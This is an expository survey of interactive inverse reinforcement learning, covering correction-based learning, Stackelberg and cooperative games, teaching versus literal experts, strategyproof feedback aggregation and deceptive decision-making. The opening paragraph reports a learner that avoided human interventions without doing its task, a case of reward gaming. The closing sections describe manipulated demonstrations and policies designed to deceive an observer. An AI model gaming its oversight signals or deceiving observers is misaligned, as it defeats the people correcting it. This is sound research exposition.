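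A learner may not need to estimate any reward parameters. The method in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (2026) instead bounds the total loss by voting among possible actions. A learner trained to avoid corrections can also avoid them without doing the task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes an algorithm that avoided interventions in a simulated lunar lander by staying away from the ground.

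A learner has identified the reward once no possible task could make it err again, however it breaks ties. Every entry of its estimate is then within ε of the truth. But a long run without corrections doesn't show that it has reached this point, since a task that would make it err may never have come up.

If the learner can choose the task rewards, it can look for its remaining errors even when the environment is fixed. It sets R = −c, so that by its own estimate every policy is worth the same. The expert still cares about the difference θ⋆ − c, and if that difference is large enough, some policy must lose more than ε. Amin, Jiang and Singh prove that the error in every state can be brought down to

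$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{(K-1)/2}}{\mathrm{spread}(X)}.$$

X contains the lists of time shares for K policies, and spread(X) measures how much those lists vary in the direction where they vary least. Formally, it is the d-th largest singular value of X after subtracting the average list. If no policy can affect some part of the state, such as the weather, the spread can be zero, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee.

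In the unchanged corridor, an expert starting on y can settle on any of the three squares. These three policies have a spread of 0.58, so with ε = 0.1 the learner can find the values of x and y to within 0.18. Without task rewards, it couldn't tell whether y was worth 0 or 0.9. However, the theorem only shows that suitable task rewards and tie-breaks exist. A learner that happens to break a tie well receives no correction, so it learns nothing from that task.

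### Does the expert notice?

The limit of 101 applies only to mistakes that the expert corrects. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defends this by saying that a suboptimal policy arguably shouldn't count as a mistake if the expert doesn't realise it is suboptimal. That is reasonable if the aim is to avoid surprising people, but an unnoticed error can still harm them.

If the expert notices each mistake independently with probability one half, the expected number of mistakes is at most 202. If the expert never notices a certain kind of mistake, the theorem sets no limit on how often the learner makes it.

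People seem to notice many errors by physical robots. In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), people reacted to almost 98 per cent of the recorded errors but volunteered information about only 58 per cent. Errors in software can be much harder to see. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an authentication function, written by the company Lovable's agent, that blocked authorised users and admitted unauthorised ones. More than 170 applications were released with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. Correcting the agent afterwards could teach it something but couldn't undo the exposure.

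Even people who are watching closely don't apply a fixed ε. *MILE* (2025) models a person's decision to intervene as depending on the effort it takes and on what they expect the robot to do next. For example, someone may grab a robot arm heading for a glass jar but not one heading for a plastic jar. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, cite their earlier finding that people intervene sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seems more competent.

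Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, asked eight people to supervise a simulated robot in three manipulation tasks. People stepped in when the robot's progress had stalled over a longer stretch, and its actions at those moments were about as good as at other times. The guarantee for single runs assumes that an expert will check each action. This study is small, but it is evidence against that assumption.

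The corrections were also unreliable. They were worse than full demonstrations by people when judged against a trained reference policy, and they didn't consistently improve the robot's chances of finishing the task. Cai and colleagues point out that the theory only requires the expert's choice to be at least as good as the learner's. But when a correction is worse than what the learner proposed, the ellipsoid algorithm may permanently discard the true reward. Cai and colleagues also give a version of their algorithm that tolerates some corrupted feedback.

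### Learning from when people step in

The ellipsoid algorithm uses only the content of a correction, but the timing of a correction is informative too. Wang and colleagues found that timing helped a robot infer, from the first moments of a correction, where the person was moving its arm. Timing added little when the robot had to learn precise constraints.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turned 876 corrections by 120 people into comparisons. They treated the corrected motion as better than the plan it replaced, and assumed that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse before the intervention. Neither comparison requires the correction to be optimal. The comparisons from before the intervention were good for predicting when someone would step in, to within about a second on average, and those from after it were good for inferring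 the goal. A model that combined them did well at both, even for people it hadn't seen in training. But the training used the true goals, and no robot has yet acted on the learned values, so it isn't known whether they would reduce the number of corrections.

Teegavarapu and colleagues tested whether better use of corrections improves performance. Their robot receives a bonus for the actions people take when they intervene, which encourages it to explore similar behaviour without having to copy it. The bonus matters less as interventions become rarer. Success rates were 10 to 50 per cent higher than with competing methods. But the robot already had a reward for completing the task, so the experiment doesn't show that it could infer an unknown reward.

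## What changes when learner and expert act in the same world?

When an expert corrects a learner, the two take turns, but in many tasks they act at the same time, and the learner's actions change what the expert can do. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies this case with a maze. The expert steers a cart through a 7-by-7 grid full of locked doors. At each step the learner can unlock two of the doors around the cart, and these doors then close again. The grid contains three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3, which disappear once the cart reaches them. Both the expert and the learner aim to maximize the total reward, but only the expert knows where the rewards are, and the learner never observes them.

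The learner starts each episode by committing to a policy. The expert sees this policy and responds with its own, and the learner then sees either the expert's whole policy or a single trajectory. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, with the learner as leader and the expert as follower. The expert does what is best given the learner's policy. In a related model, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the expert may also act to teach the learner.

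### The learner's policy is the expert's environment

Once the learner has committed, the expert faces an ordinary MDP. Let π₁ be the learner's policy, and let a and b be the actions of the learner and the expert. The expert's dynamics are then

$$P_{\pi_1}(s' \mid s,b) = \sum_a \pi_1(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a,b).$$

In the maze, choosing a policy amounts to choosing a floor plan. The earlier results about choosing environments therefore apply, but the learner can choose only among environments that its own actions can produce. It also has to collect rewards in the environment it chooses, and a floor plan that reveals a lot about the expert may be a poor one for that.

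Suppose the learner has played policies π₁¹, …, π₁ᵗ and a perfect expert has responded with π₂¹, …, π₂ᵗ. A reward r is still feasible exactly when

$$(P_{\pi_1^i,\pi_2^i} - P_{\pi_1^i,b})(I - \gamma P_{\pi_1^i,\pi_2^i})^{-1} r \ge 0$$

for every expert action b and every episode i from 1 to t. This is Ng and Russell's condition, repeated once per episode with the learner's policy built into the transition tables. Each new policy can only shrink the feasible set.

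### An environment that can confirm a guess

If the learner can produce any dynamics, a single episode can be enough to infer the expert's reward. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that the learner has a policy to which some optimal response is optimal only under the true reward, shifted and rescaled versions of it, and constant rewards.

Suppose square w is worth 0, y is worth 0.4 and x is worth 1. The expert has two actions. The first moves it to one of the three squares at random, for an expected reward of 0.47. The effect of the second depends on where the expert stands.

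| Expert's square | Chance that the second action leads to w, y, x | Expected reward | What choosing the first action shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 13%, 67%, 20% | 0.47 | y is worth at most 0.4 |
| y | 53%, 0%, 47% | 0.47 | y is worth at least 0.4 |
| x | 62.5%, 37.5%, 0% | 0.15 | x is better than w, not worse |

An expert that takes the first action everywhere must value y at exactly 0.4, on a scale where w is 0 and x is 1.

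However, the learner needs to know the value 0.4 to set these probabilities, so the construction checks a guess, whereas Amin and Singh's binary search finds the value without one. The construction also makes the expert indifferent between actions in every state but one. If the expert happened to take the second action on w, its behaviour would fit a value of 0.5 for y just as well, and the check would not confirm a correct guess.

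### Cooperating on a guess

Kleine Büning and colleagues also give an algorithm that doesn't need such control over the dynamics. The learner considers rewards that are non-negative and sum to one. In each episode, it solves a linear program to pick a feasible reward that maximises a randomly weighted sum of the state rewards. It then computes the best joint policy for that reward, commits to its own part, and adds the expert's response to its constraints.

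The average regret converges to zero with probability one if the expert responds optimally, breaks ties at random, and can expose any wrong reward that matters. A wrong reward matters if it leads to a joint policy that is suboptimal under the true reward. For each such reward, the expert must have a response that is optimal under the true reward but suboptimal under the wrong one. The expert eventually gives that response, which rules out the wrong reward and every other reward that predicts the same set of optimal responses. There are finitely many such groups of rewards, so all the groups that lead to suboptimal joint policies are eventually ruled out.

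The proof gives no rate, and the learner may never find the true reward. It can settle on any reward that leads to optimal joint behaviour.

### Two doors

The condition about detectable errors can easily fail. Suppose the expert stands in a hallway between two rooms, and the learner can unlock only one door per episode. Staying in the hallway is worth 0 and the left room is worth 0.6. The learner thinks the right room is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1.

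If the learner unlocks the left door, the expert walks in no matter what the right room is worth, so the pair earn 0.6 and the learner finds out nothing. If the learner unlocks the right door, the expert walks in if the room is worth 1 and stays in the hallway if it is worth −1. This earns only 0.5 on average, but it shows the learner what the right room is worth. From then on, the learner can unlock the better door, which earns 0.8 on average.

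With one episode left, the learner should open the left door. With two episodes left, opening the left door twice earns 1.2, while trying the right door first earns 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. Over ten episodes, always opening the left door earns 6, while trying the right door first earns 7.7.

A learner that always opens the door with the higher expected reward never tries the right-hand door. If the right-hand room is worth 1, the learner loses 0.4 in every episode, and the expert never does anything that contradicts the learner's predictions.

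Kleine Büning and colleagues' random choice among feasible rewards can help here, because it sometimes selects a reward that favours the right door. But suppose the rooms are worth 0.6 and 1 and the learner knows neither value. A perfect expert enters whichever room is open, which shows only that both are better than the hallway. No policy available to this learner lets the expert choose between the two rooms, so the algorithm would open each door half the time and lose 0.2 per episode on average, forever.

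An expert that makes mistakes would solve this problem. With β = 2, it would enter the left room 77 per cent of the time when that door is open, and the right room 88 per cent of the time.

### Putting a price on information

The learner can also include the value of information in its objective. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, have the leader choose the action u that minimises

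$$J(u \mid \hat\theta) - \rho_t\, H(u \mid \hat\theta).$$

J is the leader's expected cost under its current estimate θ̂ of the follower's parameters. H is based on Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the follower's response is to those parameters. The weight ρₜ sets how much extra expected cost the leader will accept to gain information, and it falls to zero over time.

With information measured in bits, opening the right door in the example provides one bit and lowers expected reward by 0.1, so the learner should open it if the weight ρ is above 0.1. Knowing which door is better adds 0.2 in every remaining episode, so the bit is worth less as the end approaches. This is a good reason to lower ρ over time, but a learner that doesn't know how long it will work with the expert can't calculate the correct weight.

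Chen and colleagues prove that a leader that acts only to gain information converges on the true parameters. The proof assumes that every wrong parameter would change the follower's response to every action the leader could take. The left door violates this assumption because the expert walks through it whichever parameters are true. Where the assumption holds, a leader that repeated one action forever would also eventually find the parameters, so probing can improve only the speed of learning.

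### A partner that makes mistakes

For a Boltzmann-rational expert, Kleine Büning and colleagues use a Bayesian method. The learner starts with a uniform prior over rewards and an exponential prior over β, and updates both from the trajectories:

$$P(r,\beta \mid \text{data}) \propto P(r)\,P(\beta)\prod_{i}\prod_{h} \pi_2(b_{i,h} \mid s_{i,h}, \pi_1^i, r, \beta).$$

Here i counts episodes and h counts steps. The expert's action probabilities depend on the learner's policy in that episode, so the same step to the left gives different evidence depending on which doors are open. The learner samples rewards from this distribution, averages them, and commits to a policy that is approximately best for the average reward and β.

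Finding that policy is harder than with a perfect expert. Suppose the expert can walk to a room worth 1 or into a side passage, where the learner controls a door to a prize worth 0.5. If the learner commits to opening the door, an expert with β = 2 takes the passage 27 per cent of the time, and the pair earn 0.87 on average. If the learner commits to keeping it shut, the expert takes the passage only 12 per cent of the time, and they earn 0.88. But once the expert is in the passage, opening the door is better. No single commitment is best from every state, so the usual step-by-step methods for solving an MDP can miss the best commitment. In simulation, the approximate method still did better than playing the learner's half of the ideal joint policy, especially when the expert made many mistakes.

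### The maze results

Kleine Büning and colleagues tested both methods in the maze, which has 392 states once the remaining rewards are included, and in random MDPs with 200 states and four actions for each party. The discount factor was 0.9. In the comparison condition, the learner saw responses only to its first policy, picked at random.

When the expert was perfect and its whole policy was visible, the interactive learner's regret per episode, averaged over five runs, fell well below the comparison learner's within a few episodes. In the second test, the expert had a β of 10, a value the learner didn't know, and the learner saw one trajectory per episode. Each episode had a 10 per cent chance of ending at every step, so episodes were short. Over ten runs, extra trajectories under the first policy improved the learner's estimate of the reward, but trajectories under new policies improved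 it much more.

These results are good evidence that varying the policy helps, but they provide little evidence about deliberate probing. Both methods act on their current guess, and neither chooses doors based on what they would reveal, unlike the expected-regret rule that Kleine Büning helped devise the same year. The experiments also don't include a learner that changes its policy at random, so they can't separate the benefit of varying the policy from the benefit of choosing it well.

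### When the two want different things

A car and a pedestrian at a crossing share the goal of avoiding a collision but have different destinations. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows any relationship between the learner's reward r_l and the expert's reward r_e. The learner observes its own reward and tries to infer the expert's. The paper's algorithm, BISIRL, solves one optimisation problem inside another.

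The learner has a model of each reward, with parameters θ_l for its own and θ_e for the expert's. Together they imply a joint policy π for the two parties. The lower-level problem keeps θ_l fixed. The learner plays its part of the joint policy against the real expert, records what happens, and looks for the θ_e that makes the recorded actions most likely:

$$\theta_e^*(\theta_l) = \arg\min_{\theta_e}\; -\sum \ln \pi_{\theta_l,\theta_e}(a \mid s) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta_e\rVert^2.$$

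The last term discourages large parameters. The upper-level problem then adjusts θ_l so that the resulting policy earns as much of the learner's actual reward as possible:

$$\min_{\theta_l}\; f(\theta_l,\theta_e^*(\theta_l)) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_h \gamma^h r_l(s^h,a^h)\right].$$

Mao and colleagues model a reward even though the learner can already observe it, because they want a joint policy that some pair of rewards could produce. Training the learner's policy separately wouldn't guarantee this.

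To improve θ_l, the learner needs the gradient of f, which has two parts. Changing θ_l affects the policy directly, and it also changes the best estimate of θ_e. Calculating the second part exactly requires second derivatives, at a cost that grows with the square of the trajectory length. BISIRL estimates the derivatives instead by shifting all the parameters at once in a random direction Δ, then in the opposite direction, and comparing the results:

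$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(\theta + p\Delta) - f(\theta - p\Delta)}{2p\,\Delta_i}.$$

The number p sets the size of the shift. Shifting 50 parameters one by one would require training 100 policies, whereas this method requires two. The computation now grows only in proportion to the trajectory length.

The gradient formula treats the recorded trajectories as fixed, so it omits how the expert would respond to a new policy. BISIRL therefore adapts to what the expert does but doesn't search for policies that would reveal more about the expert's objective.

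### What the 1/√K theorem bounds

The main theorem states that after K rounds of the outer loop,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb{E}\left\lVert\nabla f(\theta_l(k),\theta_e^*(\theta_l(k)))\right\rVert^2 \le O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\right).$$

The quantity on the left is the average squared length of the gradient of the learner's own objective with respect to its reward model's parameters. The learner needs about 10,000 times as many rounds to make a typical gradient ten times smaller.

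This doesn't imply that the learner recovers the expert's reward, or even that its regret is low, since the gradient is also zero at poor local optima and on flat stretches. For example, a learner that always opens the left door may be on a flat stretch, where no small change to θ_l would make it switch doors. The gradient is then zero even though the learner hasn't learned the reward for the room on the right.

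A second obstacle is that the policy model in the proofs depends only on the sum of the two estimated rewards. If entering a room is worth 0.6 to the learner and 0.4 to the expert, the model predicts the same behaviour as for values of 0.1 and 0.9. If the learner overestimates its own reward, it can therefore underestimate the expert's by the same amount, and vice versa. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the true rewards add up to zero everywhere, so the model predicts that both sides act at random.

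For rewards that are linear in known features, a corollary bounds the difference in total reward between the learned expert policy and the real one, and this bound falls as K^(−1/4). Like Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, it concerns imitation. The corollary also relies on the two policies' feature totals converging. Mao and colleagues say this follows from the main theorem but don't derive it.

### Four experiments

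In the first experiment, a game of deception, two agents treated as one learner try to reach a target while keeping an adversary away from it. In the second, a battle from the video game StarCraft II, learner and expert fight the same enemy. In the third, a robot and a person cross paths on the way to different goals. In the fourth, a defender blocks connections in a network of eight machines while an attacker tries to compromise the machines.

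The table gives the learner's average total reward over ten runs. The first column comes from ordinary multi-agent training with both true rewards known. The third comes from a method based on Kleine Büning and colleagues' work, which assumes that both parties have the same reward. The last method learns from an expert that responded only to the learner's initial reward model.

| Experiment | Rewards known | BISIRL | Shared reward assumed | Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning |
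|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 5.03 | 4.84 | 7.59 | 13.09 |
| StarCraft | 19.01 | 18.87 | 18.94 | 17.56 |
| Crossing paths | −20.22 | −21.09 | −54.20 | −101.45 |
| Network defence | −16.96 | −17.38 | −21.68 | −20.13 |

BISIRL's results were within 5 per cent of those obtained with known rewards in all four tasks. Assuming a shared reward did no harm in StarCraft, where the reward was shared, but it worsened results in the crossing and network tasks. In the crossing task, collisions increased at first as both parties learned to head for their goals, then declined as they learned to avoid each other.

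The deception results show why these scores are weak evidence about the inferred reward. The learner earned more with the two methods that made wrong assumptions than it did when it knew the true rewards. Mao and colleagues computed both sides' policies from the learned rewards before scoring them, so the learner was playing against its own model of the adversary, which can be easier to beat when the model is wrong. None of the experiments measured how close the learned reward was to the expert's true one.

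### Shared, opposed and unrelated rewards

How the learner should respond to an observation depends on how its reward relates to the expert's. If the expert walks into a particular room, a learner with the same reward should keep opening that door, and one with the opposite reward should lock it. A learner with an unrelated reward has to work out how the expert's presence there affects its own aims. Only a learner that shares the expert's reward can find out what to pursue by inferring that reward.

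When the learner's and expert's rewards are fully opposed, a learner that can see its own reward already knows the expert's, which is the same with the sign reversed. Inference is therefore only interesting for someone who can't see the payoffs. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives rank conditions under which the behaviour of two noisy opponents identifies the reward. When the conditions fail, its method returns a set of feasible rewards. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) shows that, if the dynamics are known, the error can shrink with the inverse square root of the number of observations, even when the players' rationality is also unknown.

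A learner may not need to infer the expert's objective to play well. In *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs*, Ablin and Cohen (2025) study symmetric two-player zero-sum games. They prove that a learner who never sees a payoff can compete with an opponent who knows the whole game, just by copying what that opponent does in each situation. The learner's average regret goes to zero.

In the general case, the learner needs the expert's reward mainly to predict responses. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, use the example of rangers who plan patrols without knowing what poachers value. They prove that in some games a leader that sticks to one policy can't guarantee a good strategy, however many responses it sees. Their active method chooses policies by how much they should reveal about the follower's reward. Its expected loss after K interactions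 is of order

$$R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{d}{K}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where R_max is the leader's largest possible reward and d is the number of unknown parameters. No method can do better in the worst case by more than those factors.

This guarantee covers the leader's strategy, but not whether the leader has found the follower's exact reward. That is reasonable, because rangers don't need to know about preferences that would never affect where poachers go. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) points out that a follower's mistakes are informative here too.

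In a simulated anti-poaching task, Bergerault and colleagues' method roughly matched or beat every alternative over 50 runs, including some that learned from an expert already playing an equilibrium strategy. Their theorem requires a warm-up that grows exponentially with the size of the follower's rewards and with how reliably the follower acts on them, although the method can run without one. The theorem also covers only games in which each side makes a single choice per round. In the maze, the learner would also have to steer the cart to places where the expert's choices are informative, a problem Bergerault and colleagues leave open.

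## Is the expert performing the task, teaching or misleading?

So far, the expert has acted on its own reward, whether or not it knew that a learner was watching. An expert that knows may change its behaviour to help or mislead the learner.

Suppose a warehouse robot watches a worker to find out whether a wet patch of floor is a hazard. The robot starts out thinking the patch is equally likely to be hazardous or harmless, then sees the worker walk right up to its edge. A worker who is just doing their job goes that close somewhat more often if the patch is harmless. A teacher would walk up to a hazard to point it out, but has little reason to visit a harmless patch. A misleader wants the robot to reach the wrong conclusion, so they do what a teacher would do if the opposite were true.

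| Worker's intent | Chance of walking up if harmless | Chance of walking up if a hazard | Belief in "harmless" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| performing | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| teaching | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| misleading | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |

The beliefs in the last column follow from Bayes' rule. If the robot assigns equal probability to all three intents, its belief in "harmless" rises only from 50 to 53 per cent.

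If a worker walks up to the patch on 90 per cent of a thousand passes, they are probably not just doing their job. But watching for longer can't change the odds between a teacher who knows the patch is a hazard and a misleader who knows it is harmless, because both walk up to it 90 per cent of the time. The same problem arises with two rewards that lead to the same policy. If the robot initially treats teaching as nine times as likely as misleading, it ends up assigning a 90 per cent probability to the patch being a hazard, even when the worker is misleading it.

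### A game with a shared reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rule out misleading by assuming that the expert and learner share a reward. Their model, CIRL, is a game between a human, who is both expert and principal, and a robot learner. At each step, both see the state s, choose actions a_H and a_R, and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Only the human knows θ, which describes what they want, but both know the prior probability of each θ. Because the reward is shared, the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning, with no separate reward for teaching or learning.

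The robot aims to maximise the human's reward without adopting the human's desires as its own. A robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring that person coffee, not to want coffee itself.

When two cooperating players know different things, known algorithms can take doubly exponential time to find the best pair of policies. In CIRL, the only private information is θ, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can turn the game into a problem with one decision-maker. This decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that lists what to do for every possible θ. It then sees what the human does and updates its beliefs about θ.

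The coordinator faces a partially observable MDP, an MDP where part of the state is hidden. The number of hidden states is only the number of world states times the number of possible θs, so the robot can act optimally by tracking just the current state and its beliefs about θ. The problem can still be large. With three human actions and ten possible θs, the coordinator has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules to choose from at every step.

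The solution also assumes that the players can agree on their policies before the human learns θ. In the warehouse, the worker and robot would have to agree in advance that the worker walking up to a patch means the patch is a hazard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow such an agreement, and leave open how the two would reach one by themselves.

### Why acting naturally can teach badly

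In their main example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ = 0.49. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. The robot would learn that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate would then be 0.25, so it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

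The same calculation shows that the human should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only at exactly 0.5. So behaving naturally may not be the best way to teach a robot, even when the robot expects natural behaviour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid world, where the human steered the robot for the first half of the time and the robot acted alone for the second half. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features of each location, and the robot inferred the weights with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The simulated teacher looked for the path τ that maximised

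$$\phi(\tau)\cdot\theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the reward collected on the path. The second penalises paths whose feature totals φ(τ) differ from φ_θ, the totals the robot would expect from someone with weights θ. The number η sets how much reward the teacher will give up to be understood.

In one example with two good areas, a human who ignored the robot went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that spot was. A human who was teaching visited both areas. Across 500 random rewards, teaching led to lower regret and a more accurate estimate of the reward weights. Teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderate number of mistakes. A robot learns nothing from a demonstration if it assumes the behaviour is random, and if it assumes the behaviour is perfect, it can't distinguish between the many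 rewards that predict the same path.

The simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot would interpret each path, so the experiment shows how much good teaching could help but gives no evidence that people teach this way.

### Teachers who adapt to the learner

Like a driving instructor, a teacher can watch the learner and choose the next demonstration to correct its mistakes. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) gives a convergence guarantee for such a teacher. The learner keeps an estimate θₜ of the reward parameters and adjusts it after each demonstration so that its behaviour moves closer to the one demonstrated.

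The teacher knows θₜ and the learner's update rule, and has a target θ* that would make the learner behave almost as well as the teacher. It picks the starting state and trajectory that bring the learner's next estimate closest to the target. It can't invent trajectories, since each one must be something its own policy could produce. The effect of a demonstration is

$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta^* = (1 - c_t)(\theta_t - \theta^*) + e_t,$$

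where cₜ is the fraction of the remaining distance that the demonstration removes and eₜ is a push in some unwanted direction. If every demonstration removes at least a fifth of the distance and the unwanted pushes are negligible, 21 demonstrations reduce the distance a hundredfold. The number needed to bring the learner's total reward within ε of the teacher's is therefore of order log(1/ε).

The proof allows almost no unwanted push. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, a single feature and rewards no larger than 1, the theorem requires the estimate to come within about three billionths of the target, and eₜ can be at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. Real trajectories are unlikely to be that precise, so the result describes an almost ideal teacher.

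Kamalaruban and colleagues also tried a more realistic teacher, for which they have no proof. This teacher doesn't know how the learner updates its estimate, so it tests the learner after every five demonstrations and then picks a situation where the learner's behaviour earns a very different reward from the teacher's. In a simple driving simulator, a learner that could already avoid cars and stones had to learn about grass, pedestrians and carpool lanes. The teacher concentrated on lanes with these features, and the learner improved much faster than with random demonstrations.

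The method failed when the learner couldn't represent the preference being taught. In another test, the teacher liked using the carpool lane except when police were there, but the learner could only add up separate values for "carpool lane" and "police". The teacher kept demonstrating this preference, and the learner ended up worse overall than with random demonstrations.

A teacher that can't observe the learner at all can still help it by ordering the demonstrations well. In *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Troussard, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2020) had the teacher present the highest-reward demonstrations first, which roughly halved the learner's final error in three grid worlds.

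A learner that responds quickly to a good teacher may also be easy to mislead. Kamalaruban and colleagues conclude that fast convergence makes this type of learner vulnerable to anyone who tampers with its demonstrations.

### Mistaking one intent for another

If some people teach and others just do the task, which should a learner expect? In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call people who just do the task literal and those who teach pedagogic. A literal robot assumes that people are literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that they are pedagogic.

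Suppose a robot doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass, and sees someone take the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal person picks grass or pavement at random, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it's fine. Starting from even odds, a literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, becomes 67 per cent sure that grass is forbidden. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, becomes certain. The literal robot is right but less sure than it should be if the person was teaching, while the pedagogic robot is certain but wrong a third of the time if the person was literal.

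Milli and Dragan prove that assuming teaching when there is none is the worse of the two mistakes in any game with a shared payoff U. Let H₀ and R₀ be the literal human and robot, and H₁ and R₁ the pedagogic ones. Then

$$U(H_0,R_1) \le U(H_0,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_1).$$

The first inequality holds because R₀ is the best response to H₀. The second holds because a teacher does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does, and the third because R₁ is the best response to H₁.

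The theorem does not settle which robot to build. A pedagogic robot could still do better on average if nearly everyone teaches and it learns much more from them. The second inequality also assumes that people who try to teach help the robot, which may not be true of clumsy teachers.

Milli and Dragan looked at data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people moved through grid worlds with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. The others also earned the points scored by a learner who would see their demonstration. This second group was more likely to visit several safe colours or walk in loops over safe tiles.

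As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot inferred the reward less accurately from literal people than the literal robot did from people who were teaching. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot had been better in simulations where people followed the teaching model exactly, so it lost its advantage because real teachers didn't follow the model.

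One reason is that people differ. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70 per cent of the people asked to teach. Simulating that mixture lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90 per cent and hardly affected the literal robot's. This explains only part of the gap, because at 90 per cent the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead.

Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people's actions better did not help either. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict actions better overall and still be worse for inferring rewards. Inference depends on how much more likely an action is under one reward than under another, and a model can estimate this badly while predicting common actions well.

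These results favour the literal robot when the learner is unsure whether people teach. They don't cover experts who mislead, because the proof relies on a shared payoff.

### When several people want different things

A learner that serves several people gives each of them a reason to exaggerate their preferences. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) tested for this weakness in a robot that pools everyone's demonstrations and infers a single reward from them. Two simulated people each provided one trajectory in a 5-by-6 grid. The second person liked two kinds of square about equally and didn't care about a third kind.

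The attack works because the robot matches the average of the two demonstrations. If the second person wants the robot to spend 10 steps in some area, and the first person spends none there, the second person should aim for 20. The program looked for a trajectory close to this exaggerated target that still gave the second person a good reward during the demonstration.

When the first person liked one of the same kinds of square as the second, the second person did best by demonstrating honestly. When the first person liked only the third kind, the program found a dishonest demonstration that served the second person better. The second person had the advantage of knowing the first person's demonstration in advance.

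Combining demonstrations more cleverly can't solve this in general. Fickinger and colleagues adapt a theorem from voting theory to the case where demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does afterwards. They show that if a deterministic rule gives everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do, it must either restrict the robot to two possible trajectories or let one person decide.

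Comparisons have the same problem. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study systems trained on several people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. They show that one dishonest person can make the average result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, someone who disagrees with everyone else claims a strong preference about a feature that neither they nor anyone else cares about, which gives them great influence over the policy.

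A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by lying. With k people, any strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best achievable average, or a tenth with ten people. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore accept a small incentive to lie. Their method estimates each person's reward weights separately and takes the median for each feature, with an allowance for uncertainty.

Suppose three people put the value of a feature at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If the third person instead claims 100, the average jumps from 0.53 to 33.6, but the median stays at 0.5. The remaining incentive to lie shrinks as each person answers more questions, if the questions cover all possible policies well and the learner can vary the features independently. The policy approaches the best one as more people take part, but each person must then also answer more questions.

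### Decoys and false answers

An expert may also want the learner to fail. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025) presents policies that fool an observer who uses inverse reinforcement learning. A policy can lead the observer to some wrong conclusion, no matter which, to a particular wrong conclusion, or to the view that a true and a false goal are equally likely. In the first case, the policy maximises its reward plus a bonus for visiting states and taking actions at different rates from the best honest policy. The possible loss of reward grows in proportion to the weight on this bonus.

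The policies were tested on a simulated network with five machines, some of them decoys. An attacker watched the machines' behavior and tried to work out which ones were real. When only one machine was real and the attacker used a neural network, it identified the real machine in all 100 runs with a deception weight of 0.3 and in none with a weight of 0.4. A higher weight was not always better, since at 0.9 the attacker succeeded 42 times.

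Across all three kinds of deception, the defenders kept at least 98 per cent of the best possible reward. The loss may have been unusually small here, because a decoy's rewards were only 1 per cent as large as a real machine's, so odd behaviour by decoys barely reduced the total. The attacker also treated everything it saw as genuine.

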